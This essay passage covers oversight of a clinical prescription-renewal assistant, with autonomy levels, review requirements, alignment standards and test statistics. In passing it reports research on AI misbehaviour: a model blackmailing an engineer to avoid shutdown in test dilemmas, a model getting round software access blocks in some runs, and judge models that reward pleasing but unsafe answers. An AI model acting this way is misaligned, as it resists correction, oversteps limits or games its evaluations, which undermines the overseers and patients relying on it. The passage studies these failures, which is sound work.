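Suppose the assistant only drafts advice (A1). It notes that the patient's kidney function has fallen and suggests a lower dose, and the clinician writes the order. The alignment evidence needs to show that the advice is faithful to the record, states its uncertainty and is not biased towards what the patient asked for. A slanted summary can mislead a clinician who has no time to read the full record. Override is easy because the clinician can ignore the advice, provided they can open the record and are free to disagree. Utah's draft would protect some of that freedom by barring hospitals from requiring clinicians to use a tool as a condition of employment.

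If the assistant prepares an order for one-click approval (A2), its defaults matter more, because an order that nobody changes goes out as written. The clinic group needs evidence of what the assistant does when the record is incomplete, especially whether it refers the case to a clinician or fills the gap with a plausible dose. The override now has to include a hold on every order, a screen showing the relevant results, and a way to reject or change the order that is about as easy as approving it. The group also has to measure the catch rate, because its safety case depends on reviewers finding errors.

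If the assistant renews low-risk drugs alone (A3), the alignment evidence has to be sufficient without a reviewer checking each renewal. The group would need to test the finished product on the drugs and patients in its scope, including patients who push for an early renewal or leave out a side effect. It should also use ordinary software to enforce a fixed list of low-risk drugs, instead of letting the assistant decide which drugs qualify, so that a patient cannot talk the assistant into treating a blood thinner as routine. Because override now happens after the assistant renews a drug, staff need a way to cancel the renewal before the pharmacy dispenses it and to switch the function off, and patients need a way to reach a person.

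*The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and colleagues, 2025) proposes letting the AI act alone on a subset of cases and support clinicians on the rest. Delegation can free clinicians' time for the remaining cases, but whether patients benefit depends on how that time is used.

Suppose 4,000 of the clinic group's 10,000 monthly requests are for low-risk drugs, and those drafts contain 10 of the 100 significant errors. When reviewers check everything and catch 60% of errors, 4 of those 10 reach patients, along with 36 of the other 90. If the assistant handles the low-risk drugs alone, all 10 reach patients. The reviewers can then spend their 333 hours on the other 6,000 drafts, or 3 minutes and 20 seconds per draft instead of 2 minutes. If they still catch only 60%, the total reaching patients rises from 40 to 46. It falls below 40 only if the extra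 time raises their catch rate above about 67%. If the group cuts reviewers' hours instead, it has no reason to expect that improvement.

### When approval becomes routine

A system documented as A2 can operate as A3 in practice. If 1% of drafts contain a significant error, a reviewer who spends two minutes on each draft will see one about every three hours and 20 minutes. Approving a draft takes one click, while rejecting it may mean typing a reason and phoning the patient. Reviewers under pressure to clear a queue may soon start approving drafts at a glance.

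Suppose the clinic group's reviewers properly read only one draft in ten. If the 100 errors are spread evenly, 10 are in the drafts they read properly. The reviewers catch 6 of those, and the other 94 errors reach patients, even though the log still shows 10,000 approvals by qualified staff.

That is about twice the 46 errors from the limited A3 arrangement, even if its reviewers had not improved. The nominal A2 system is worse because it acts almost unsupervised on every drug, including the dangerous ones, and nobody has asked for the evidence that such independence would need.

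Utah's draft deals with this problem directly. It defines meaningful review as a licensed provider evaluating the specific output for the specific person before it reaches them, with authority to change or reject it. Nonalgorithmic lists five practices that would not count:

- reviewing some outputs and letting the rest through unread
- looking at an output once the patient already has it
- verifying that the software worked or that every field is filled in, and nothing more
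- treating a clinician's silence as approval
- overloading reviewers, or leaving them without the time or information to judge each case

The clinic group's hurried reviewers would fall under the last of these. In Utah, the group could then be running an autonomous system without the required state agreement, whatever its contract calls the product.

The last item is also the hardest to enforce, because the draft's test depends on the reviewer's circumstances, which a quick look at the software won't reveal. Liu and Liu's condition that approval be "informed" is hard to enforce for the same reason. Two assessors could disagree about whether the same approval screen makes a system A2 or A3, and Liu and Liu call for independent studies of how well assessors agree. Approval times in the log are a useful early sign of whether approval is informed. If the median is four seconds, the clinic group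 can either give reviewers fewer drafts or classify the system as A3 and meet the stricter conditions.

Asking reviewers to try harder is unlikely to be enough. Craven (2026) reports in *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools* that Chevon Rariy, a member of the FDA's advisory committee on digital health, said expecting burnt-out clinicians to audit every output is "not realistic or sustainable long term". Reviewers' time may be better spent on the cases where a mistake would be hardest to undo. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2026) similarly argues that oversight is most meaningful before high-consequence or irreversible actions and least meaningful as a "nominal final review".

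### Earning authority as clinicians do

New doctors gain authority gradually. They pass examinations, treat patients under supervision and take on more as their supervisors come to trust them. Bakul Patel of Google and David Blumenthal of Harvard's school of public health proposed in JAMA Health Forum that generative AI should follow a similar path. In Craven's account, a system would take certification examinations, work under expert clinicians as residents do, and be retrained and recertified over time. The FDA could run the process, or a new public-private board could certify and decertify systems.

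They mainly argue that nobody can test every possible conversation before launch, so a single approval cannot establish how a product will behave afterwards. Medicine already handles this problem with doctors, since no exam covers every patient they will meet. The argument holds even though Patel's employer sells AI and his proposal would give such products a route to independent practice.

The AMA's framework for agentic AI, released in October 2026, takes a related view. Its starting principle is that agents must have supporting evidence and keep performing well to carry out clinical functions. Its four questions cover which tasks an agent may perform, in which situations, and who is accountable for what it does, according to Vaidya (2026), in *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare*. The headline of Bruce (2026), in *AMA*, describes this as clinical authority that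 AI must earn.

The AMA does not want AI to hold a licence, however. Its *Who can be licensed as a physician?* says "Not AI". In June 2026 the AMA's delegates had adopted the principle that AI should be an assistive tool and not an autonomous decision-maker. That principle is hard to reconcile with A3 unless a physician remains responsible for each delegated action. The AMA represents physicians, who have an interest in keeping this authority, though patients also benefit from having someone who can be held to account.

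### How far the comparison holds

A doctor's competence usually carries over from one case to the next. A doctor who knows to check kidney function before renewing a drug will look for the result whether it is a number in the record or a scanned letter. An assistant might handle the number correctly but miss the letter. Its examination score would then be a poor guide to how it handles patients whose results come as scanned letters, so the clinic group has to test it on the kinds of records the group keeps.

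Supervised practice helps with that, but it takes many cases to detect rare errors. A system with the clinic group's 1% error rate has about an 8% chance of making no significant errors in 250 cases, roughly the length of the supervised phase in Utah's pilot. If its supervisors catch only 60% of errors, the chance that they catch none rises to about 22%.

Medical licensing relies on the assumption that the person who passed the examination is the one who will see patients next month. But an assistant's developer can switch to a new language model overnight, and the old model's record is weak evidence of how the new one will handle renewals. Any authority the assistant has earned should therefore apply only to a particular version and configuration, and after a significant change the assistant should return to supervised work until it has passed again.

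An assistant can also repeat a mistake about kidney tests at every clinic that runs the same version, whereas a doctor with the same blind spot endangers only that doctor's own patients. But a developer can run thousands of identical test cases on each new version, which no hospital could ask of a resident, and clinics with the same configuration can pool their results. Reassessment could therefore be more frequent and more thorough than for doctors.

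Good performance alone should not qualify a system for every kind of authority. In *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care*, a companion paper about AI that controls physical equipment, Liu and Liu (2026) argue that competence is necessary but that the chance of recovering from a failure should limit what a system may do. They ask whether people can detect the failure, interrupt it, and reverse it or compensate for it, and whether its consequences are bounded. The same questions apply to prescriptions, and are a reason to delegate the hay fever tablet long before the blood thinner, even if the assistant's error rate were the same for both.

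Evidence for delegation is still scarce. Ardic (2026), in *Clinical AI agents*, found that most research on such agents is technical validation, proofs of concept and conceptual frameworks, and that relatively few studies evaluate them prospectively in routine care. Liu and Liu say that greater autonomy is optional and that A1 or A2 may remain the right level. The clinic group could reasonably keep all its renewals at A2 for now, as long as its reviewers have time to read them.

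## Writing the alignment requirement

Even if the clinic group keeps every renewal at A2, where a reviewer approves each one, it still has to write down how the assistant should behave, because its reviewers still miss 40 significant errors a month. It can structure this description using alignment plausibility, the standard that Williams and colleagues proposed.

### Three levels taken from clinical practice

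People trust a therapist they have never met partly because a professional body publishes a code of ethics, a training programme teaches therapists to apply it, and a supervisor goes through their cases with them for as long as they practise. Williams and colleagues want developers to provide an equivalent of each.

| Level | Clinical counterpart | What the developer has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Value specification | Professional code | A written statement of values, specific enough for the clinical use |
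| Training | Professional education | Methods that build those values into the model, and measurements of whether they worked |
| Oversight | Clinical supervision | Monitoring that finds drift and slow harm during use, and a route for acting on it |

The other two levels depend on value specification. Without it, training has no stated target and overseers have nothing to compare the product's behaviour with. Writing the values down also lets people such as clinicians dispute them, which they can hardly do with a tendency that a model picked up from millions of ratings.

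Training has two main phases. A developer first trains the model on a huge body of text, then uses example answers and ratings of its replies to turn it into an assistant. Williams and colleagues note that the text contains stigmatising attitudes towards conditions such as schizophrenia, and that several models have repeated them. They want developers to choose the text more carefully and, in the second phase, to reward "clinically appropriate friction", such as a gentle challenge to a patient's belief. The patient may not enjoy being challenged, so a system that learns from users' approval will tend to avoid it.

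Oversight is the least developed level. Even good therapists have supervisors, because nobody notices all of their own habits. The equivalent for a chatbot would be a review of many conversations with the same user, checking for signs such as growing dependence. If the review turned up a problem, the developer would revise the written values or the training.

### Why the standard borrows from biology

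A company seeking approval for a new health product usually has to explain why the product should work. The maker of a cuffless blood pressure monitor, for instance, might show how the light signal it reads tracks blood flow. This is called biological plausibility, and it gives a regulator reason to think that good results reflect a real cause and would happen again.

Alignment plausibility is meant to do the same for behaviour. If a therapy chatbot handles 500 test conversations well, the regulator still needs a reason to expect it to handle the next one well. The chatbot's values, training and oversight are supposed to provide that reason.

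The claim covers a finished product with a defined use, population and set of controls. One language model could run both a therapy app and a renewal assistant, each with its own instructions, filters and screens, so good evidence about the model would establish little about either product. The clinic group might claim that the October version of the assistant drafts renewals for the group's adult patients in line with the written values, with a reviewer approving each draft. If the group added children or removed the reviewer, it would need a new argument.

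Williams and colleagues illustrate the standard with TheraGPT, a fictional therapy product. The main claim is that people can trust TheraGPT not to harm its users and to benefit them. Three claims support it, one for each level, and the developer breaks each into smaller claims supported by evidence. The evidence for a training claim might be that clinicians rated the example answers and that the trained model followed the values more often than the untrained one. Williams and colleagues consider each of the three claims necessary for the main claim, and the three together sufficient. Because TheraGPT has no users, the example shows how to organise such an argument but not whether the argument predicts safe behaviour.

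### Turning a value into a requirement that can fail

Williams and colleagues take several values from clinical practice, including "honest engagement over collusive validation". Collusive validation means going along with a person's harmful belief to keep them comfortable. Any developer could claim to follow this value, and no tester could fail a product against it, because it doesn't specify a situation or a behaviour.

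Developers of general-purpose models publish longer statements, often called constitutions, but these are also broad. Professor Yuval Shany describes Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models as mostly broad standards rather than clear-cut rules, according to the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*. Breadth makes sense for a model that people ask about everything. But Williams and colleagues point out that constitutions of this kind contain no instruction to withhold reassurance when it would reinforce a patient's avoidance. They want the professions and people who have lived with the conditions to write a clinical constitution that includes one.

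Some evidence suggests that specific wording helps. In *Domain-Specific Constitutional AI*, Lyu, Song and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of a small language model on mental health conversations. One learned from vague principles, such as "Ensure access to critical resources", and the other from specific ones, such as including the number of the US suicide and crisis line. The models then answered 100 questions, and trained evaluators marked each answer out of 50. The untrained model averaged 13.74, the vague version 18.29 and the specific version 24.08. An untrained model three times the size averaged 19.92.

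Part of that gain was close to teaching to the test, since one of the five marks was for providing crisis resources. Even the specific version averaged only 2.69 out of 10 for responding consistently in critical situations. A developer could truthfully report a large improvement in a product that nobody should offer to a suicidal patient, so a requirement needs a pass mark as well as clear wording.

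A usable requirement has five parts. For the therapy value, they might read as follows, with invented figures.

| Part | Requirement for a therapy chatbot |
|---|---|
| Situation | A user states a distorted belief as fact and wants agreement, such as "she didn't reply, so everyone hates me" |
| Required behaviour | Acknowledge the distress, and ask what else could explain the event |
| Forbidden behaviour | Agree with the belief, or encourage the user to act on it |
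| Tolerated failure rate | Forbidden behaviour in at most 2 of 100 conversations |
| Test | Clinicians write conversations in which the user repeats the belief for ten turns, and two other clinicians mark the replies |

The ten turns matter because a chatbot may respond well at first and give in later. The table also separates clumsy replies, which lack some of the required behaviour, from harmful ones, so a developer could set a looser limit for clumsy replies.

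The clinic group's assistant faces a similar problem when a patient presses for an unsafe prescription renewal. A patient with failing kidneys might write that they have taken the same dose for years, that they are flying tomorrow and that their last doctor never objected. The assistant must decline the renewal, explain why and refer the patient to a clinician.

| Part | Requirement for the renewal assistant |
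|---|---|
| Situation | A patient presses for a renewal that the record shows to be unsafe |
| Required behaviour | Draft a refusal, explain the reason in plain words, and refer the case to a clinician the same day with the date the patient's supply runs out |
| Forbidden behaviour | Draft the renewal, or leave the abnormal result out of the summary |
| Tolerated failure rate | Forbidden behaviour in at most 1 of 100 such requests |
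| Test | Run the finished product on each case twice, once with a neutral request and once with a pressing one |

The date is there because stopping some drugs suddenly is dangerous, and a bare refusal could do more harm than the renewal.

Running each case twice helps the group find the cause of a failure. If the assistant refuses the neutral request but renews the drug when the patient insists, it is giving in to pressure, which is an alignment failure. If it renews both times, it has probably missed or misunderstood the kidney result, which more training on handling insistent patients would not fix.

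The group can choose the tolerated rate by working back from the number of errors it is prepared to accept. Suppose 200 of its 10,000 monthly requests are of this kind and the assistant wrongly renews 20 of them, a failure rate of 10%. Those 20 are among the 100 significant errors it drafts each month. At a rate of 1%, it would wrongly renew only 2, and the total would fall to 82. If reviewers still caught 60%, about 33 errors would reach patients instead of 40. The reduction is worthwhile, but most of the group's errors have other sources and need their own requirements. No finite set of test cases could demonstrate a rate of zero, even though zero might look more responsible.

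The group also needs a limit on wrong refusals. Otherwise, an assistant that refused everybody who sounded upset would pass. Suppose another 1,000 patients a month press for renewals that are safe. If the assistant may wrongly refuse at most 3 in 100 of them, up to 30 people a month will wait unnecessarily for a clinician. The group can decide whether that is acceptable, which it could not do when the value was stated without numbers.

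### What each method can guarantee

Developers and hospitals have five main ways to make a product meet such a requirement.

| Method | What it can do | What it cannot guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Written constitution | Give trainers, testers and critics one text to work from | That the model behaves as the text describes |
| Fine-tuning on clinicians' judgements | Make good replies more likely, even in cases nobody listed | The same reply every time, or good replies in unfamiliar situations |
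| System instructions | Change behaviour without retraining the model | That the model follows them when a patient pushes back |
| Retrieval from approved sources | Put current guidelines and results in front of the model | That the model uses them correctly |
| Output filters | Stop outputs that break a stated rule | Detection of harm that no single output reveals |

Developers can use a constitution to shape a model's behaviour through a training method called constitutional AI, which Lyu and colleagues used. The model drafts a reply, criticises it against the written principles and revises it, and the developer trains the model on the revisions. A model then picks the reply in each pair that better fits the principles, and the developer uses those choices for further training. The method ties training to a text that anybody can read, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will follow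 that text. Anthropic warns in *Claude's Constitution* that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the document. Anthropic also wrote it for its general-access models, and some of its specialised models don't fully fit it. A hospital that buys a specialised product should therefore ask which text, if any, its developer used.

Fine-tuning means further training on a smaller set of examples. For the renewal assistant, clinicians could write good refusals or choose the better of two drafts. The assistant would learn from them things that are hard to put into rules, such as how to refuse a frightened patient kindly. It would also learn their habits, so if the clinicians who rate the drafts tend to give in to insistent patients, the assistant will too.

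System instructions are standing prompts that accompany every request. They are cheap, and a hospital can often write its own, but their effects are hard to predict. In *MedConstBench*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave ten openly available models 800 medical ethics questions, half of them clinical dilemmas. Each model answered first without ethical instructions, and then with instructions based on the American Medical Association's code, on World Health Organization (WHO) guidance, or on the rule "first, do no harm". The researchers scored the answers from 0 to 2 on each of four principles: respecting patients' choices, avoiding harm, doing good and fairness.

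The WHO text produced the best overall score on the clinical dilemmas for eight of the ten models. But it cut Llama-3-8B's score from 1.57 to 1.25, while the AMA text raised that model's score to 1.67. The do-no-harm rule lowered the overall scores of five models, some by tiny amounts, and lowered eight models' scores for respecting patients' choices. A hospital therefore can't assume that instructions that worked elsewhere will help. Yang and colleagues suggest rejecting any instructions that lower a model's score on any principle by more than 0.1. The clinic group could adopt this check each time its developer changes the model.

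With retrieval, the product looks up documents and gives them to the model along with the request. Unlike the others, it addresses missing information, since an assistant that never saw the kidney result has no reason to refuse to renew the drug. It does little for an assistant that sees the result and renews the drug anyway.

Filters come closest to a guarantee when they are ordinary software with an exact rule, like the fixed drug list for an assistant at A3. The clinic group could also hold every order for a certain drug if the latest kidney result is below a set value or more than a year old. But this rule needs the result as a number, so it wouldn't work on a result in a scanned letter, and it can't produce a good explanation for the patient. Some filters are language models that check whether a reply is acceptable, and these can also make mistakes. The group should use code for whatever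 it can state exactly and rely on the model's training for the rest.

### When one model marks another

Training uses a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the developer wants, and proxies can fail badly. *Artificial superintelligence alignment in healthcare* (Ueda, Walston et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical system that is trained to reduce deaths in intensive care and learns to turn away the sickest patients. It also describes a real algorithm that used the cost of past care as a proxy for need. The algorithm underestimated the needs of Black patients because they had less access to care, so the health system had spent less on them. Using clinical measures of health instead made the results much fairer.

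Constitutional AI adds more proxies. Clinicians' values become a text, a judging model interprets the text, and the developer often trains another model to imitate the judge's choices at scale. The assistant then learns from the imitating model. Williams and colleagues worry that if the judging model has learned to favour pleasing answers, alignment is in effect supervising itself. A better constitution would not solve this, because the same judge would interpret it.

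Suppose the clinic group's developer uses a model as a judge to mark 200 of the assistant's replies to patients who press for unsafe renewals. Clinicians would fail 20 of them, but the judge fails only 8 because it passes 12 in which the assistant renews the drug with a polite warning. The developer therefore reports a failure rate of 4% when the true rate is 10%. If the developer then trains the assistant on the judge's marks, the assistant learns that a polite warning makes an unsafe renewal acceptable, which raises its score without making patients safer.

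Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) wanted to select good examples for training Claude to behave ethically. In *Teaching Claude Why*, they report that using the model that normally scored Claude's replies during training to select examples worked worse than a simple check that Claude had not misbehaved. They believe that the scoring model, like Claude itself, had a poor sense of appropriate behaviour in those situations.

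Using several judges helps to some extent. In the study by Yang and colleagues, the other nine models marked each answer, and their combined marks matched human judgement substantially better than a single judge's did. But averaging can't remove a fault that all the judges share, and models that learned from similar text and ratings may well share some. The clinic group should ask its developer to have clinicians mark a sample of replies without seeing the judge's marks, and to report how often the clinicians and the judge disagree and in which direction.

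### Whether the training carries over to new situations

No developer can train an assistant on every patient it will meet, so a requirement about insistent patients is useful only if training on some of them also improves how the assistant treats others.

Kutasov and colleagues studied this with fictional dilemmas in which an AI could reach its goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer about to shut it down. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in 22% of the test cases. Training it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI behaved well lowered the rate only to 15%. When the examples also included good reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%.

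The researchers then trained the model on conversations less like the test, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. This matched their best results from the similar scenarios with about a twenty-eighth of the text. The model also did better on a broader set of automated checks, whereas training on near-copies of the test had improved the test score without reducing misbehaviour on separate audits. A developer who trains on cases much like a hospital's test can therefore pass the test while making it less informative.

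When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, nearly all of its safety training consisted of conversations without tools. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that this had been enough for chat, but not for a model that uses tools. The clinic group's renewal assistant prepares orders, so evidence that it talks to patients well may not show how well it prepares those orders.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had less success with a related method. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), its researchers trained one copy of a model on 230,000 documents about AIs behaving well and another on as many about AIs behaving badly. The copies differed as expected on multiple-choice questions similar to the documents in content. On tests where the model had to carry out tasks, neither differed significantly from a model that had seen no such documents. The researchers deliberately left out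 the usual safety training afterwards and used only one kind of document, so the result doesn't contradict Anthropic's. But it suggests that success depends heavily on training details that a hospital won't see.

Anthropic's later *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) states that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. It also reports that a recent Claude model is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Reading a model's reasoning is one way to check whether it refused an unsafe renewal for the right reason, and that check becomes weaker if the model leaves more of its reasoning unwritten.

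Results are more encouraging for faults that researchers can already measure well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods for ten such faults, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in longer conversations and on larger models, and beat the methods that 28 experienced researchers produced in up to eight hours. Anthropic cautions that nobody checked whether the gains last through extensive further training on other tasks. Commercial models often get such training, so an improvement may not carry over to the next version of an assistant.

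The clinic group should withhold whole kinds of situation from the developer, as well as individual cases. For example, it could share its kidney cases and withhold cases in which a relative presses on the patient's behalf or the danger comes from a second drug. If the assistant failed 1% of the kidney cases and 8% of cases of the withheld kinds, it would have learned more about kidneys than about insistent patients.

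### Whether the three levels are enough

Williams and colleagues go too far in calling the three claims jointly sufficient. An assistant that always declines unsafe renewals still has to recognise that a renewal is unsafe. If it misreads a scanned letter or the laboratory results feed fails, it can follow its values and still draft the wrong dose. Assurance therefore requires ordinary evidence that the product is accurate and reliable, as well as alignment plausibility.

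The claim that a product benefits patients needs still more support. Doctors once had good biological reasons to think that suppressing irregular heartbeats after a heart attack would save lives. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in the late 1980s, the drugs suppressed the irregular beats, but more patients died on the drugs than on placebo. Similarly, a therapy chatbot could follow its constitution exactly in challenging distorted beliefs and leave its users no better. Williams and colleagues require evidence that the product conforms to its values in practice, but only a comparison of patients' outcomes can show whether those values lead to better health.

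The three claims are easier to defend as necessary. A developer should write down values even if a good trial has already shown that patients benefit, because the developer may later change the model. The regulator then needs some reason to think that the new version will behave like the old one, and a stated set of values with tests attached is a reasonable place to look for it.

### Who chooses the measures

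Williams and colleagues would let developers choose their own metrics, as companies do when they argue for biological plausibility. This helps because a therapy chatbot and a renewal assistant fail in different ways, and because a fixed official test would encourage developers to train for it, with the results that Kutasov and colleagues found. But developers could also choose whichever metric makes their product look best. In the earlier example, the clinic group's developer could report either 4% or 10% for the same replies, depending on who marked them.

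The proposal allows a compromise in which regulators name the areas that evidence must cover and set minimum expectations. A buyer can do something similar by contract. The clinic group could specify the situation, the forbidden behaviour and the tolerated rate, and let the developer decide how to meet those terms. The developer should also commit to its measures before it sees the results, so that it can't try ten measures and report only the best result.

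### Whose values count

Ueda and colleagues distinguish the technical problem of getting a system to follow chosen values from the normative problem of choosing them. Medical ethics doesn't settle the choice, because its principles conflict. Mugu, Carr and colleagues write in *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics* (2025) that patient autonomy often takes precedence when they do. The renewal requirement seems to put autonomy second, because it requires the assistant to refuse something the patient clearly wants.

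A patient with terminal cancer might ask to renew a painkiller that is damaging their kidneys, knowing about the damage but preferring to be comfortable. A doctor might well agree, and refusing on grounds of long-term health would be unkind. The requirement handles this case because the assistant must refer the patient to a clinician as well as decline the request. The clinician can then talk to the patient and approve the drug. The group could also have the assistant refer palliative patients without drafting a refusal. A therapy chatbot with no clinician to refer to doesn't have this option, so its developer has to decide more of these conflicts in advance.

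Cultures also differ, for instance on how much relatives should take part in a patient's decisions. Williams and colleagues want a clinical constitution to allow a defensible range of approaches above a universal minimum standard. This is sensible, but somebody still has to decide what belongs in the minimum, and clinicians may want to include things that patients regard as their own business. The clinic group could have clinicians and patients draft the requirement together and record where they disagreed, so that a later reviewer can see that the group made a choice.

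Agreeing on the values doesn't ensure that the assistant will apply them with every patient. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026) uses 300,000 real conversations to measure how the values Claude expresses vary between models and languages. If the clinic group's patients write in English, Polish and Urdu, it should test the requirement in all three, because an assistant that resists pressure in English may give in more easily in another language.

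### The case for adopting the standard early

Williams and colleagues want regulators to adopt the standard before the science of measuring alignment matures. They point out that pharmacology also took decades to develop, and argue that a deliberately aspirational standard would give developers clear expectations and push them to build the missing tests. The threshold for an acceptable argument would rise as the science improved.

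The work by Chen and colleagues gives this some support by suggesting that developers can reduce a fault quickly once good tests for it exist. It also points to a risk that developers will tend to work on faults that already have tests, such as sycophancy in a single conversation, and give less attention to harms that build up over months. A regulator that adopted the standard could counter this by naming the missing measurements and setting dates for them.

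## Testing the model against the requirement

The clinic group will tolerate forbidden behaviour, such as drafting the renewal, in at most 1 of 100 unsafe requests from insistent patients. It needs its own test to find out whether the assistant stays within that limit. Published results can help the group anticipate faults, but they come from other products doing other tasks.

### A test plan for the renewal assistant

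Staff begin by listing hazards, the ways the assistant could hurt somebody. Pharmacists might name renewing a drug at the old dose after a bad kidney test, overlooking a second drug that interacts with it, or refusing to renew a drug that is dangerous to stop. Complaints and past prescribing errors will add others. The list should include omissions, because people easily overlook them in a draft that reads well.

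They then write cases for each hazard. Each case has a patient record, a request and the correct decision, which two clinicians agree on before the test. The cases should resemble the group's real requests, including misspelt messages, missing results and scanned letters. Rare dangers need extra cases, because a sample that matches the usual mix of patients might include only one or two on a blood thinner. The group should report the results of these extra cases separately so that they don't distort the overall rate.

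The group also sets its pass criteria before anyone sees a result. It has to decide how many cases to use, how many failures to accept, and who settles disagreements between markers. If it leaves these open, it will be tempted to call an awkward failure unrealistic and exclude it from the results.

Testers run each case through the finished product several times because the product's answers can vary. Suppose the assistant wrongly renews a patient's drug in one run out of ten. Ten runs would reveal that fault about 65% of the time, compared with 10% for a single run.

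Clinicians mark the drafts without knowing which version of the assistant produced them. They mark what the assistant did, so a draft that explains the danger well but still renews the drug fails. The group repeats the test whenever the developer changes something that could affect the assistant's behaviour.

### How much a clean run proves

An assistant that fails occasionally could still pass all 1,000 tests by chance, so a perfect result would not prove that the assistant never fails.

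If the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05**

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the rule of three, which gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

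After 1,000 clean tests, the bound is 0.3%. At that rate, the assistant would make 30 errors a month in the group's 10,000 requests. To support a claim of 1 in 10,000, or one error a month, the group would need about 30,000 clean tests. Marking them at two minutes each would take 1,000 hours.

The failure limit for insistent patients is only 1%, and showing that an assistant meets it takes about 300 tests without a failure. But a plan that allows no failures will often reject an assistant that meets the limit. If the true failure rate is 0.2%, there is still a 45% chance of at least one failure in 300 tests. The group can reduce this risk by running more tests and allowing a few failures.

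| Failures allowed | Tests needed to support a limit of 1% | Chance that an assistant with a true rate of 0.2% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 55% |
| 1 | 475 | 75% |
| 3 | 775 | 93% |

All three plans protect patients equally well because an assistant with a true rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing each one.

These numbers depend on the tests being independent, but repeated runs of one case are not. If the assistant handles a particular kidney patient correctly once, it will probably do so the next nine times. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 100 medical cases and ten variants of each. Clustering of results within a case ranged from 0.5 to 0.85, on a scale where 0 means no clustering and 1 means that every variant gives the same result.

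If the clinic group's 1,000 tests were 100 cases run ten times each, and clustered to the same extent, a standard correction would make them equivalent to only about 115 to 180 independent tests. The upper bound would then be roughly 1.7% to 2.6% instead of 0.3%. Once the group has run each case often enough to see whether the assistant is consistent, the group learns more from testing new cases than from repeating old ones.

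The cases also have to represent real requests. Suppose 5% of the group's patients have results that arrive as scanned letters, and the assistant makes an error for 10% of those patients. That would be 50 errors a month, and a test without scanned letters would miss all of them, however many cases it included.

Small differences between situations can change whether a model tries to get round a restriction. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which a second model had just blocked one of GPT-6 Astra's actions. Astra never tried to get round the block. In a similar test, the obstacle was a warning or an access error from the software it was using, and Astra tried to get round it in 19% of runs. Someone who had seen only the first result might have concluded that the model complies with restrictions.

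Finally, if the developer replaces the underlying model after 30,000 clean tests, the group can't carry over the bound of 1 in 10,000.

### What the published tests have found

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, consists of 5,000 health conversations. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop it. They wrote a rubric for each conversation, listing what a good reply should and should not contain, and a model grades replies against it. Average scores had doubled within a year, but the models' worst replies to the same questions scored about a third below their average. A patient receives one reply, which may be one of the worst, so the clinic group should report its assistant's worst scores as well as the average.

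Scores on the original test rose quickly, from 32.0 for GPT-4o to 67.2 for a reasoning version of GPT-5 in OpenAI's 2025 results. These scores are not comparable with more recent ones because OpenAI now adjusts for length. A longer reply has more chances to include something on the rubric, even if readers would not want a reply that long. OpenAI also believes that differences between leading models on the test are becoming mostly noise, and recommends a successor, HealthBench Professional.

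The successor covers clinicians' own tasks, such as consultations, documentation and research. The table gives length-adjusted scores out of 100. All come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement except Astra's score, which OpenAI later raised from 63.4 after finding that it had set up the test incorrectly.

| Model | HealthBench Professional score |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60.9 |
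| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 52.1 |

Fable 5.1 scored lower than the older Fable 5. This may be partly because OpenAI used answers from Opus 5 when Fable 5.1's provider refused a question. Either way, a hospital can't assume that a newer version will do better.

A score of 64.7 is useful for comparing models, but the clinic group can't convert it into a failure rate for insistent patients. A reply can lose points for leaving out something merely useful, so the score does not mean that 35% of replies are dangerous. It also does not mean that the model is worse than a doctor. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that the older GPT-5.4 beat physicians who had unlimited time and internet access.

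OpenAI has also published a figure closer to a failure rate. Digital Watch's *OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Clinicians and HealthBench Professional* reports that physicians tested 6,924 conversations before the product's release and rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate, leaving about 28 that they did not. The test is large enough to measure such a rate fairly well, but at 0.4%, the clinic group's 10,000 monthly requests would still produce 40 such responses a month.

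MedSafetyBench, a 2024 dataset by Han, Kumar and colleagues, contains harmful medical requests based on the American Medical Association's ethical principles. Medical models of the time did poorly on it but improved after further training on safe replies, though these results are now mainly of historical interest. The dataset also tests a different problem from the clinic group's, because a model that refuses to help someone deceive a patient may still give in to a patient who sincerely wants a dangerous drug.

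### Harm from what a model leaves out

NOHARM, the test by Wu and colleagues, addresses harm more directly. They took real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford and changed details so that nobody could identify the patients. Physicians then rated 4,249 possible actions across 100 cases, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Three physicians judged each action, which counted as a severe error only if all three agreed on the severity.

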